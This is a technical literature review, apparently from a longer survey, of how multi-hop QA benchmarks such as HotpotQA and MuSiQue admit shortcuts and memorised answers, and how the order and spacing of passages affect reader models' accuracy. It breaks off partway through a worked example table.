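Min and colleagues also tested people on 200 of HotpotQA's "bridge" questions, in which an entity links the two passages. A group that saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1. Another group answered the same questions without the supporting passage that lacked the answer and still scored 82.1.

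They then classified 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both passages. Another 35 had distractors too weak to compete with the answer. For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal. In 26 more, part of the question was enough to identify the answer. Eight were one-hop questions, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers. The human loss of 5.3 points is lower than one might expect if 27% of the questions need both passages, perhaps because people could sometimes guess correctly between two or three plausible candidates.

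Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tried to block such shortcuts with better distractors. One HotpotQA question asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. The reader is meant to identify Kasper's father, Peter, and then find that he was voted "World's Best Goalkeeper". But only one passage mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote, so a reader can find the answer by matching those words, without using the family connection. Jiang and Bansal found shortcuts of this kind in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

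To remedy this, they added altered copies of the answer passage. In the Schmeichel example, a copy names someone else and gives the title as "World's Best Defender". The original answer remains correct, but word matching now leads to two candidates. When these copies replaced some of the distractors, the exact match score of HotpotQA's recurrent baseline fell from 42.3 to 26.7. For 96.3% of the questions it newly got wrong, the predicted answer overlapped with an altered copy.

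Training on the fake passages raised the score to 37.7. Jiang and Bansal then compared scattering the fakes at random with putting them all at the front, and the scores were nearly the same (37.65 and 37.72). Doubling the number of scattered fakes lowered the score to 34.14. The content of the distractors mattered much more here than their placement.

The recovery after training doesn't necessarily mean that the reader had learned to follow the chain. Min and colleagues picked distractors that single-paragraph BERT was likely to mistake for the answer passage, and the model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After the model was trained on similar distractors, its F1 recovered to 60.1. This model can't follow a chain between paragraphs, so it must have used other cues.

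### Disconnected reasoning

Single-paragraph BERT scores well without combining passages, but this doesn't show that ordinary readers work the same way. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) estimated how much of an ordinary reader's score could come from disconnected reasoning, which means picking out facts from separate parts of the input without using one to find or interpret another.

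Their example asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives the same year for India's independence. A reader that connects the facts uses the year to find India, but a disconnected reader can look for the only fact that dates a country's independence.

The probe runs the reader once without the cold-war fact and once without the fact about India, then keeps the answer with the higher confidence. If the reader returns "India" with confidence 0.8 in the first run and another country with confidence 0.3 in the second, the combined answer is "India". Neither input contained both facts, so the probe counts the question as solvable by disconnected reasoning. For questions with n supporting facts, the probe tries all 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways of dividing them into two groups (three ways for three facts, seven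 for four) and counts the question as solvable if any one of them succeeds.

For each question, Trivedi and colleagues took the lower of the model's normal score and its probe score as the part that disconnected reasoning could explain. XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, and disconnected reasoning could explain all but 17.5 points of that. The recurrent baseline scored 60.2, with roughly the same number of points left unexplained. Most of XLNet's advantage could therefore have come from better disconnected reasoning.

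A reader might do badly on the probe only because it wasn't trained on inputs with missing facts, which would make the remainder look too large. Trivedi and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the readers on 1% and then 5% of the probe data, and the results barely changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that takes one paragraph at a time and, as expected, it scored nearly the same on the probe as on the normal questions.

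The probe can also err in the other direction. If a reader learned the date of the cold war in training, deleting the passage that gives it doesn't change the reader's answer, even if the reader connects the date to India. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe is unfair to such readers and propose a stricter test. The reader must also recognise whether the passages contain enough information, both when all the supporting facts are present and when some are missing. A reader that remembers the date can still notice that the text doesn't give it. When they trained XLNet to do as well as possible by disconnected reasoning, it reached 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the stricter test.

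### Deleting the first hop

Huang and colleagues dealt with prior knowledge by checking for it. They deleted the passage for the first hop from MuSiQue questions, and separately asked the model the first-hop question with no passages at all. This let them separate questions where the model already had the missing fact from those where it didn't. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B, with the full input before each arrow and the reduced input after it:

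| Reader | First-hop fact | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Not known | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 |
| Fine-tuned | Known | 57.5 → 52.2 | 40.7 → 41.6 | 54.3 → 54.3 |
| Prompted to reason step by step | Not known | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 |
| Prompted to reason step by step | Known | 40.2 → 30.0 | 30.8 → 39.7 | 20.7 → 23.9 |

The fine-tuned reader lost 27.7 points on two-hop questions where it lacked the first fact, but only 5.3 where it had the fact, so many of its answers depended on the information in the first passage. It still answered 36.2% of the questions correctly without that information, even though MuSiQue's filters were meant to exclude questions with this kind of shortcut.

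On four-hop questions, removing the first passage made hardly any difference. A longer chain gives the model more places to start. Suppose a question asks where the coach of the Diamond Head MVP's team was born. Without the tournament report, the remaining passages still link Hield to the Kings, the Kings to their coach, and the coach to a birthplace. If they mention only one coach, the model can start there and ignore the tournament. Huang and colleagues also point out that the models should have declined to answer when the evidence was incomplete. They compared forward and backward order on the same dataset, so many of the longer questions in that comparison may not test the whole chain.

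The knowledge check covers only the first hop. A model that can't name the tournament's most valuable player may still have memorized the final answer or another fact later in the chain.

### Answers from memory

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, gave models the questions without any passages. GPT-4o's answers were an exact match for 41% of HotpotQA questions, 35% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 27% of MuSiQue questions. With the passages, its exact-match score was 69% on HotpotQA and 72% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Smaller models also answered some questions from memory. Qwen2.5 7B got 26% right on HotpotQA, though only 9% on MuSiQue.

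Fang and colleagues also rewrote questions to contradict the originals while keeping the passages the same. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time, and GPT-4o 18% of the time. The researchers see this as a sign of memorisation, but the original answer was still in the passages, so a model that gave too little weight to the question could have found it there.

Some models have seen the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives examples of a model continuing a test set with the next questions and their answers. A model can also learn from Wikipedia where Hield plays without seeing HotpotQA. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) distinguishes the two cases and argues that conventional contamination checks can't detect such broad knowledge. Both kinds of memory affect a shuffling test in the same way.

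Models can answer fewer questions from memory in other datasets. *NovelHopQA* (2025), which asks about long passages of fiction, reports 1% to 6% accuracy for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1 without the text. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, tested its 1,604 questions on three models without the source material and discarded 190 that several models could answer.

Current models still answer many of the older datasets' questions after losing supporting evidence. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. For questions that a model answered correctly with the full input, they deleted the evidence for one hop at a time. They removed a whole paragraph for MuSiQue and the supporting sentences from one article for the other two datasets. The failure rate is the share of deletions that made the model's answer wrong, averaged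 first within each question and then across questions. As a control, they deleted irrelevant text of similar length.

| Dataset | Failure rate | Accuracy, full input | Accuracy, irrelevant text deleted | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |

The control deletions had almost no effect, so the models were not simply reacting to a shorter input. But the models failed less often on HotpotQA than they would have if they had relied only on one-passage shortcuts. A model that needs only the answer passage should fail after one of the two possible deletions, or 50% of the time. Even if all the failures on HotpotQA came from deleting evidence in the answer passage, the models would have failed after only about a third of those deletions (2 × 16.6%).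 In the other cases, they must have remembered the answer, guessed it or found it in the remaining text.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions, replacing the people and things in them with invented ones and adding complete chains that lead to wrong answers. In their example, Evan Hale's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the two manuscripts are in different museums. To say where the son's manuscript is, a reader has to work out which man is the son. The failure rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy with the full input stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%.

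A smaller experiment with 73 of the questions separated the effects of these changes. The failure rate rose from 23.3% on the original questions to 57.9% after Tao and colleagues changed the names and rewrote the evidence, and to 91.3% after they also added both kinds of competing chain. Memory and shortcuts both seem to have helped the models on the original questions, but the rewriting also split some facts into several parts, so the first increase doesn't measure memory alone. Tao and colleagues caution that a failure after deletion doesn't show how the model used the evidence internally.

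### Choosing questions for a shuffling test

If a model can answer a question from one passage or from memory, a stable answer under reordering is not evidence of reasoning. Such questions also dilute any effect of order on the overall score. Suppose 27% of questions need both passages, as in the hand count by Min and colleagues, and order matters only for these. An overall drop of 2 points would then mean a drop of about 7.4 points (2 / 0.27) on those questions.

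An experimenter could therefore run the removal test first and keep only the questions that the model answers correctly with the full input and incorrectly when either supporting passage is removed. Each question would need several runs. Otherwise, the selection would include some questions on which the model's answers vary from run to run and fit this pattern by chance, and those answers would also change more often under any reordering.

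Questions like the rebuilt MuSiQue ones would suit this test, since most correct answers to them depend on every hop. If a model gave the same answers to the selected questions with the passages in forward and backward order, we could conclude that it uses both passages whichever comes first.

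## Average accuracy when passages follow or reverse the reasoning chain

Huang and colleagues compared forward and backward order on all 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set, about half of which take two hops. They did not first select the questions that need the full chain.

Each question appeared with its passages in forward order, in backward order and in the dataset's original order, which is arbitrary. For two-hop questions, the original order is therefore forward about half the time, so its accuracy should fall roughly midway between the other two.

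The experiment covered eight causal models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and three from Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion). Huang and colleagues tested them in four ways: answering directly, reasoning step by step first, after fine-tuning on MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions, and after the same fine-tuning with bidirectional attention across the input. They also tested five Flan-T5 models without further training. These are the results for two mid-sized models:

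| Reader | Accuracy, original order | Change in backward order | Change in forward order | Forward minus backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, direct answer | 28.59 | −1.78 | +0.74 | 2.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, step by step | 36.24 | −2.03 | +2.03 | 4.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 58.05 | −2.36 | +1.41 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned, bidirectional | 62.96 | −1.45 | +0.33 | 1.78 |
| Flan-T5 xl (3B) | 47.33 | −2.44 | +2.19 | 4.63 |

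Forward order did best in every row, but Qwen2.5 7B isn't typical of the models that had no fine-tuning. The next table gives the gap between forward and backward order for all the models:

| Readers | Average gap | Range | Models that did better in forward order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, direct answer | 0.32 | −1.66 to 2.52 | 4 of 8 |
| Causal, step by step | 0.69 | −1.03 to 4.06 | 4 of 8 |
| Causal, fine-tuned | 4.26 | 2.68 to 8.06 | 8 of 8 |
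| Fine-tuned, bidirectional | 1.58 | −0.21 to 3.44 | 7 of 8 |
| Flan-T5 | 3.16 | 0.12 to 4.63 | 5 of 5 |

Before fine-tuning, neither passage order consistently gave the causal models higher accuracy. After fine-tuning, all eight were more accurate when the passages followed the reasoning chain than when they reversed it. The gap was largest for the smallest Qwen model, at 8.06 points, and smallest for the 14B model, at 2.68 points.

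### Which gaps are larger than chance

Every question appears in both orders, so the gap depends only on the questions that switch between right and wrong. Let f be the share of questions that switch and n the number of questions. When the gap is small, its standard error is approximately

√(f / n)

and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. The published averages don't reveal f, but we can try several values. With 2,417 questions, the margin is 1.3 points if 10% of questions switch, 1.8 if 20% do and 2.5 if 40% do.

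The gaps for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B (3.77 points) and Flan-T5 xl (4.63 points) exceed all three margins. The 2.52-point gap for direct answers is also larger than chance unless about 40% of the questions switch. The 1.78-point gap with bidirectional attention is larger than chance only if fewer than about 20% of the questions switch.

Comparisons with the original order are less certain because each difference is only about half the gap between forward and backward order. The forward gains of 0.74 and 0.33 points are within even the smallest margin. Flan-T5 xl's changes of more than 2 points in each direction exceed the 20% margin, as does the fine-tuned Qwen model's loss of 2.36 points in backward order.

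The two tables draw on 37 gaps, so one or two could pass a 95% significance test by chance. The agreement among all eight fine-tuned models is therefore better evidence than any single result, although the models were tested on the same questions, so their results are not fully independent. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per setting, but a lucky training run would raise a model's accuracy in both orders, so it wouldn't by itself create a gap.

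### A preference that the training order did not teach

The order of passages in the fine-tuned readers' training data was almost uncorrelated with the reasoning chain (rank correlation 0.0013). Unlike the forward-order readers that Wang and colleagues trained in 2019, these readers therefore could not learn a fixed position for the answer, and copying the usual order of their training data would not have made them favor forward order.

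The result narrows the possible explanations. One that remains is that fine-tuning taught the models to connect the passages, and that a causal model can do this more easily when the context passage comes first. Huang and colleagues describe the forward preference as emerging through fine-tuning.

Position bias is another possible explanation, because forward order also moves the answer passage closer to the question. If two supporting passages placed at random among 20 swap positions, the answer passage moves seven places on average.

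However, position bias alone would predict a larger forward preference before fine-tuning, because in a separate test of spacing, the placement of the supporting passages affected Qwen2.5 7B more before fine-tuning than after. Instead, the average forward preference across the eight causal models rose from 0.32 points for direct answers to 4.26 after fine-tuning. This is only indirect evidence against position bias as the full explanation, since the spacing test covered just one of those models.

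### Changing the causal mask

To test the role of the mask, Huang and colleagues replaced it with one that lets every token in the input attend to every other:

M(i, j) = 0 if i ≥ j, or if i ≤ c and j ≤ c
M(i, j) = 1 otherwise

Here i is the position of the attending token, j is the position of the token it attends to, and c is the context length. A value of 0 allows attention and 1 blocks it. The first condition is the ordinary causal rule, and the second removes that restriction within the context. Attention within the answer stays causal because the model still writes the answer one token at a time.

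With this mask, the words "Sacramento Kings" can attend to the tournament report even in backward order. If the causal mask contributes to the forward preference, the gap should shrink. It shrank in all eight models, from an average of 4.26 points to 1.58. Accuracy in the original order also rose for every model, by 0.54 to 7.79 points, though the smallest of these increases could reflect chance differences between training runs.

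The causal mask can't fully explain the advantage of forward order. The causal models had the same mask before fine-tuning, when they showed no consistent preference. Flan-T5 encodes its input with bidirectional attention, but it did better in forward order without any training on MuSiQue.

Huang and colleagues also tested T0 and T0pp, which have a similar encoder-decoder architecture, and found no forward preference. These models' training tasks are a subset of Flan-T5's, so the researchers attribute the difference to the training data, though they did not identify which of the additional tasks might be responsible. Together, the results suggest that training can create a forward preference and that the causal mask strengthens it in the fine-tuned models.

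### A larger effect on implied relations

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two types of two-hop question from 2WikiMultihopQA. The 5,234 "compositional" questions link two facts through an entity, as the Hield question does. The 1,549 "inference" questions phrase two steps as a single relation, such as "grandfather" for a father's father. They reused the fine-tuned models, which had been trained only on MuSiQue.

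| Reader | Compositional accuracy | Forward minus backward | Inference accuracy | Forward minus backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, direct answer | 42.19 | 1.43 | 13.82 | 3.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 54.78 | 3.33 | 33.25 | 11.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned, bidirectional | 61.04 | 0.96 | 40.99 | 4.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | 51.60 | −6.59 | 24.47 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 58.98 | 1.41 | 46.35 | 5.87 |
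| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, bidirectional | 62.84 | −0.04 | 56.10 | 1.68 |

The fine-tuned Qwen model scored almost 12 points higher on the inference questions in forward order than in reverse, about three times its gap on MuSiQue. One reason may be that these questions don't mention the intermediate relation. A model that answers immediately has to work out that relation while processing the passages, and forward order presents the facts in the sequence it needs.

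Results with step-by-step reasoning give some support to this explanation. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B reached 49.52% on the inference questions when it reasoned first, with a gap of 1.35 points. Llama 3.1 8B reached 59.85%, with a gap of 1.29 points in favour of backward order. If 20% of questions switched, the margin for this test would be 2.2 points, so neither gap is clearly different from zero. A model that has written down the father's name can search all the passages for it, whatever their order. But on MuSiQue, Qwen2.5 7B had a larger gap with written reasoning (4.06 points) than without it (2.52 points).

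Llama 3.1 8B is also a clear exception to the forward preference. When it answered compositional questions directly, it scored 6.59 points higher in backward order, far more than chance would explain with over 5,000 questions. A small average difference across off-the-shelf models can therefore hide large differences in individual models. The reason for Llama's backward preference isn't clear, and the preference disappeared after fine-tuning.

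### Separating order from distance

Supporting passages can be in forward order without being next to each other. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the distance between them separately, using Qwen2.5 7B and Flan-T5 xl. They kept the supporting passages in forward order, put the last one at the end of the input, and inserted zero to five distractors between each pair. Accuracy generally fell as the distance grew, but the fine-tuned versions of Qwen lost less. The same pattern appeared on 2WikiMultihopQA, which has only ten short passages per question.

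This test doesn't fully separate distance from position. Because the last supporting passage stays at the end, adding distractors pushes the other supporting passages towards the front. In a two-hop question with 20 passages, the context passage moves from position 19 to position 14. Accuracy could fall because the model has to connect facts that are further apart, or because it makes less use of a passage in the middle.

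Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, varied both the position of the supporting passages and the distance between them. They gave 20 passages per question to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model MPT-7B. The supporting passages were next to each other in five arrangements and apart in three or four others. An output counted as correct if it contained the accepted answer.

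The table shows the accuracy of direct answers to two-hop questions. The column headings give the places of the two supporting passages. The last column is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by separating the passages, after allowing for their positions. We calculate it by comparing accuracy at places 10 and 15, for example, with the average for the adjacent pairs at 10–11 and 15–16, then doing the same for the other three separated pairs. This assumes that the effects of the two passages' positions add together.

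| Model and dataset | 1 and 2 | 10 and 11 | 19 and 20 | 10 and 15 | Average cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HotpotQA | 76.7 | 71.4 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2WikiMultihopQA | 65.8 | 58.0 | 63.1 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MuSiQue | 56.2 | 41.2 | 52.7 | 38.2 | 1.2 |
| MPT-7B, HotpotQA | 51.9 | 46.5 | 53.2 | 41.5 | 6.2 |
| MPT-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.8 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 26.9 | −0.1 |
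| MPT-7B, MuSiQue | 30.4 | 20.8 | 36.4 | 22.2 | 1.0 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that models do better when the supporting passages are adjacent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, position mattered much more than separation. Moving an adjacent pair from the start to the middle lowered its MuSiQue accuracy by 15 points, while separating the passages lowered it by about 1 point on average. MPT-7B on HotpotQA is the only case in the table with a large drop from separation.

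Memory may explain part of the difference between datasets, because the placement of a passage matters less if the model already knows the answer. Without any passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but only 14% of the MuSiQue questions. On four-hop questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which compare the results of two chains, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy stayed between 88.7% and 91.3% in all nine arrangements.

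Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on two-hop MuSiQue questions in all nine arrangements, but the gap between the start and middle positions was still 14 points. Replacing the passages with short summaries reduced this gap to 5 points, but accuracy at the start fell from 56.2% to 39.5%.

In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect of distance in a task with no reasoning chain. The model had to list every row of a long table that matched a condition, such as people from a given country. The researchers increased the space between the matching rows, of which there were about ten, in 16 steps while keeping the input at roughly 32,000 tokens. They chose the starting place at random to reduce the influence of position.

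GPT-4o mini found all the matching rows when they were adjacent, 84.5% when they were about 240 tokens apart, and 80% at the widest spacing of about 3,600 tokens. Moving the whole block of adjacent rows to different positions in the input never lowered its score below 96%. Qwen2.5 72B scored 100% when the rows were adjacent, 81% at the 240-token spacing, and 83% at the widest spacing.

Most of the loss occurred as soon as other text separated the rows, and further distance added little. Adjacent rows are easy to copy once the model has found the first one, but scattered rows require a new search each time. This could explain the sudden drop even if the model has no difficulty combining facts. Two-hop questions differ because the model usually needs one fact to identify the next and doesn't have to list them all.

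In a programming task, Tian and colleagues found no steady decline in scores with distance. GPT-4o mini scored 54.6% at the closest spacing, 54.8% at the widest, and between 41.6% and 68.9% at the spacings in between. They built each task from 15 to 20 hand-labelled examples, so fluctuations of this size may be largely due to chance.

### Why some studies report larger drops

The accuracy of *GenSco*, the system that arranges passages in the order of the chain, dropped more than that of most of the models on MuSiQue. It uses GPT-3.5 to split the question into simpler ones and a smaller model to choose a passage for each. GPT-3.5 then answers from the passages in the order they were chosen. On 250 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, shuffling these passages lowered exact match from 44.4 to 38.0 in one version and from 41.6 to 38.4 in another.

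The first drop is only 16 questions and the second is 8. If 20% of the questions switched between right and wrong, the 95% margin would be 5.5 points, and only the first drop would exceed it. If more than about 27% switched, neither drop would exceed the margin.

Comparing shuffled with unshuffled passages also differs from comparing forward with backward order, because a random shuffle leaves two passages in their original order half the time. If every question used two passages, a 6.4-point drop from shuffling would correspond to a forward-backward gap of about 12.8 points. The better comparison with MuSiQue is therefore the difference between forward and original order, which averaged 2 points for the fine-tuned causal models.

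The two inputs also differ because *GenSco* leaves out the passages it didn't select, so shuffling rearranges nearly all of the evidence instead of a few passages among 20. Its prompt puts the question first, so the last passage comes right before the model's response. If that passage contains the answer, shuffling can move it earlier. The drop could therefore come from breaking the chain or from moving the answer.

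The position test by Liao and colleagues produced even larger differences. Their one-billion-parameter reader scored 14.3 F1 points higher with the supporting passages first than with them in random places, and 9.6 points higher than with them last. Putting the supporting passages first also groups them together and moves the distractors back.

Grouping alone probably doesn't explain the benefit, since grouped passages in the middle did almost no better than scattered ones. With 300 test questions, a difference of half a point is well within chance. The prompt puts the question before the evidence, so the first passages are closest to it. Huang and colleagues put the question after the passages, so the last ones are closest. "First" and "last" therefore refer to different distances from the question in the two studies.

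The reader was trained on only 500 questions per arrangement, which may also have made the effect larger. With 4,000 questions and a 14B model, putting the supporting passages first raised F1 by only 2.6 points on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, three training runs gave gains of 7.0, 5.9 and 2.4 points, so a single run can be misleading.

Truncation is unlikely to matter on HotpotQA, where inputs averaged about 1,500 tokens and the limit was 3,072. On MuSiQue, 36 of 300 inputs were too long, but the gain was still 7.5 points on the questions whose supporting text was fully visible.

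They also tested the 14B model without fine-tuning, which is closer to the off-the-shelf tests by Huang and colleagues. Moving the supporting passages to the front raised F1 by 3.5 points on HotpotQA, 4.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 9.7 on MuSiQue, though some of the MuSiQue gain may come from avoiding truncation.

### No comparable test of current models

No published 2026 study appears to compare forward and backward passage order on frontier models, or on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The closest study is by Paruchuri and colleagues, who tested 18 models in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini-Pro 3.1. They randomly shuffled passages from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and measured how often answers changed. They did not separate orders that follow the reasoning chain from those that reverse it, so their results don't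 show whether these models are more accurate with forward order.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) describes a related test on reasoning models. When the researchers shuffled the lines of a completed chain of reasoning and asked the model for the final answer, accuracy barely changed. But those lines already contain the intermediate results, and perhaps the answer itself, whereas a model given separate passages still has to work out how they connect.

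Passage order may matter less for reasoning models, since the two models that reasoned step by step on 2WikiMultihopQA showed no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders on the inference questions. However, these were 7B and 8B models prompted to reason that way, and one of them still did better in forward order on MuSiQue. Testing a current reasoning model on both types of question, with its written reasoning on and off, would show whether that reasoning makes it less sensitive to the direction of the chain.

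## How single answers change across all orderings

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 7% of questions right only in forward order and another 5% right only in backward order. Its accuracy is only 2 points higher in forward order, but reversing the passages changes whether it is right on 12% of the questions. To find these questions, researchers give the model a small set of passages in every possible order and compare its answers to each question.

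### Every order of the supporting passages

Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, tested every order of the supporting passages for a sample of MuSiQue questions. They drew 200 questions for each number of hops and removed all the distractors. A question with k supporting passages has k! orders, so the two-hop questions had 2 orders each, the three-hop questions 6 and the four-hop questions 24. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and the smaller Phi-3.5 mini each gave 6,400 answers, one for each order of each question.

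For each question, Yu and colleagues ranked the passage orders by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, then compared the average F1 of the top-ranked and bottom-ranked orders. The gap was at least 10 points for every model and grew with the number of hops, reaching 26 points. They call this the misordered context problem and attribute it to the causal mask, because a model that processes text from left to right may receive the facts in an unhelpful order. They expect distractors to widen the gap.

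The gap alone doesn't support that explanation, because the "best" order is whichever one worked best for a particular question and model. It could be forward for one question and backward for the next. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the best order followed the reasoning chain. By chance, it would follow the chain for half of the two-hop questions, a sixth of the three-hop questions and one in 24 of the four-hop questions.

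In a second experiment, closer to a normal input, Yu and colleagues added distractors until each question had five passages, then ran all 120 orders. For a two-hop question, 60 of these are forward and 60 are backward, so comparing the two halves would show whether the direction of the chain matters. Instead, they again sorted the orders by the probability of the correct answer. Repeating the passages in the prompt helped most in the lowest-ranked orders, but selection could explain part of that pattern, because orders picked for their low scores will tend to move back towards the average after almost any change to the prompt.

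### Choosing an order by its result

Ranking passage orders by the probability of the correct answer is nearly the same as ranking them by whether the model gets the question right. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each token is at least as likely as the whole answer. If the correct answer has a probability above 0.5, so does each of its tokens, and a model that always picks the most likely next token will produce that answer. An experimenter who ranks orders this way is therefore using the outcome to decide which ones to call best and worst.

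A three-hop question shows how much this matters. Suppose the reader is right in each of the six orders with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that at least one order gives the right answer, and the chance that all six do, are

1 − 0.4⁶ ≈ 99.6% and 0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%

The model answers 60% of questions correctly under each of the six orders. If the best order were picked separately for each question, accuracy would be 99.6%. Picking the worst order each time would give 4.7%, a gap of almost 95 points.

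Real answers to the same question are far from independent. As a more realistic example, suppose a reader gets 50% of questions right in every order and 30% wrong in every order. On the remaining 20%, each order is right or wrong with equal chance. Average accuracy is again 60% in every order. The table gives the best-worst gap, in percentage points, for both examples:

| Supporting passages | Orders | Gap if all answers are independent | Gap if 20% of questions are unsettled |
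|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 48.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 94.9 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 24 | 100.0 | 20.0 |

The gaps in the last column are about as large as many that Yu and colleagues measured. They also grow with the number of passages, only because longer chains have more orders to choose from. Some orders may really be better for some questions, but neither the size of the measured gaps nor their growth with the number of hops is enough to show this.

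With two passages and right-or-wrong scoring, the link to the mean order effect is simple. Let a be the share of questions that the reader gets right only in forward order, and b the share it gets right only in backward order. Then

best-worst gap = a + b
mean order effect = a − b

In the opening example, the gap is 12 points and the average is 2 points, because changes in opposite directions add up in the gap but cancel in the average.

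Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) had already used this kind of measure on multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They used the right answers to arrange the options for a model's highest and lowest scores, then subtracted the lowest from the highest. GPT-4 had a gap of 13.1 points even where its accuracy was above 90%. The gap helps in judging how much harm an unlucky or hostile arrangement could do, but users can't expect to reach the highest score, because they can't choose the best order without knowing the answer.

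### Keeping the answer passage in first place

In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mostly questions that need no reasoning chain. Their main sensitivity test used Natural Questions, in which one Wikipedia passage is typically enough to answer a question. The reader model received five retrieved passages, including one with the answer, which can be ordered 120 ways. They also fixed the answer passage in each of the five places in turn and reordered the other four, which gives 24 orders per place.

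The perturbation success rate is the proportion of "successful" reorderings, meaning ones that produce a wrong answer, among 1,000 sampled questions. This could mean the share of all orders that produce a wrong answer or the share of questions with at least one such order. The second reading is probably correct, because the first would put Llama 3 8B's accuracy below 20% whenever the answer passage came third or later, yet the model scored 45.8% on the full test set with the same retriever.

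The table gives the rate for three versions of Llama 3 8B. The second was fine-tuned to answer when the passages contain the answer and to reply "I don't know" when they don't. The third, RetRobust, was trained on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages.

| Place of the answer passage | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | RetRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.8% | 47.2% | 35.5% |
| Second | 71.4% | 66.2% | 75.5% |
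| Third | 81.9% | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Fourth | 85.5% | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| Fifth | 84.4% | 82.6% | 88.9% |

Even with the answer passage fixed in first place, the model without fine-tuning got about half of the questions wrong in at least one order. This test resembles the control that swaps two distractors, because both leave the answer's position and any chain unchanged. The definition of the failure rate doesn't clearly exclude questions that the model gets wrong in every order. If the rate includes them, fewer than half of the answers changed from right to wrong.

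The rate mostly rises as the answer passage moves later. As in the experiments by Liao and colleagues, the prompt puts the question before the passages, so the first passage is closest to the question. Zhang and colleagues describe the same general pattern for the Qwen3 models, where the rate levels off or dips slightly after the third or fourth position. Larger Qwen3 models were less sensitive to order but still clearly affected.

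Average accuracy changed much less. On Natural Questions, shuffling the retrieved passages lowered the ordinarily fine-tuned reader's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.4% and RetRobust's from 41.8% to 38.1%. On HotpotQA, their accuracy fell by 4.8 and 2.3 points, respectively. These tests used a different retriever, but the main reason for the contrast is that the answers shuffling corrects offset those it spoils in an average, whereas the perturbation success rate counts a question if even one of the 24 orders spoils its answer.

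*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports another small effect. Shuffling each question's pool of documents lowered accuracy by an average of 1.40 points across five models, with an uncertainty interval from 0.16 to 2.64. The shuffle came before the system selected documents, so some of the loss may come from the reader receiving different documents.

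Answers can also depend on order when there are no passages. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested models on questions about small sets, with the elements in every possible order. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether the set "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" contains the character sequence "East", but got it wrong when "Clubs" and "Spades" were swapped. The question requires no multi-hop reasoning and has almost no text, so an answer that changes with order isn't by itself a sign of such reasoning.

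### What each measure is for

The Hield question can show how the measures differ. With the tournament report, the Nuggets passage and the Hield passage there are six orders. Suppose the reader gives these answers:

| Order of passages | Direction of chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, Nuggets, Hield | Forward | Sacramento Kings |
| Tournament, Hield, Nuggets | Forward | Sacramento Kings |
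| Nuggets, tournament, Hield | Forward | Sacramento Kings |
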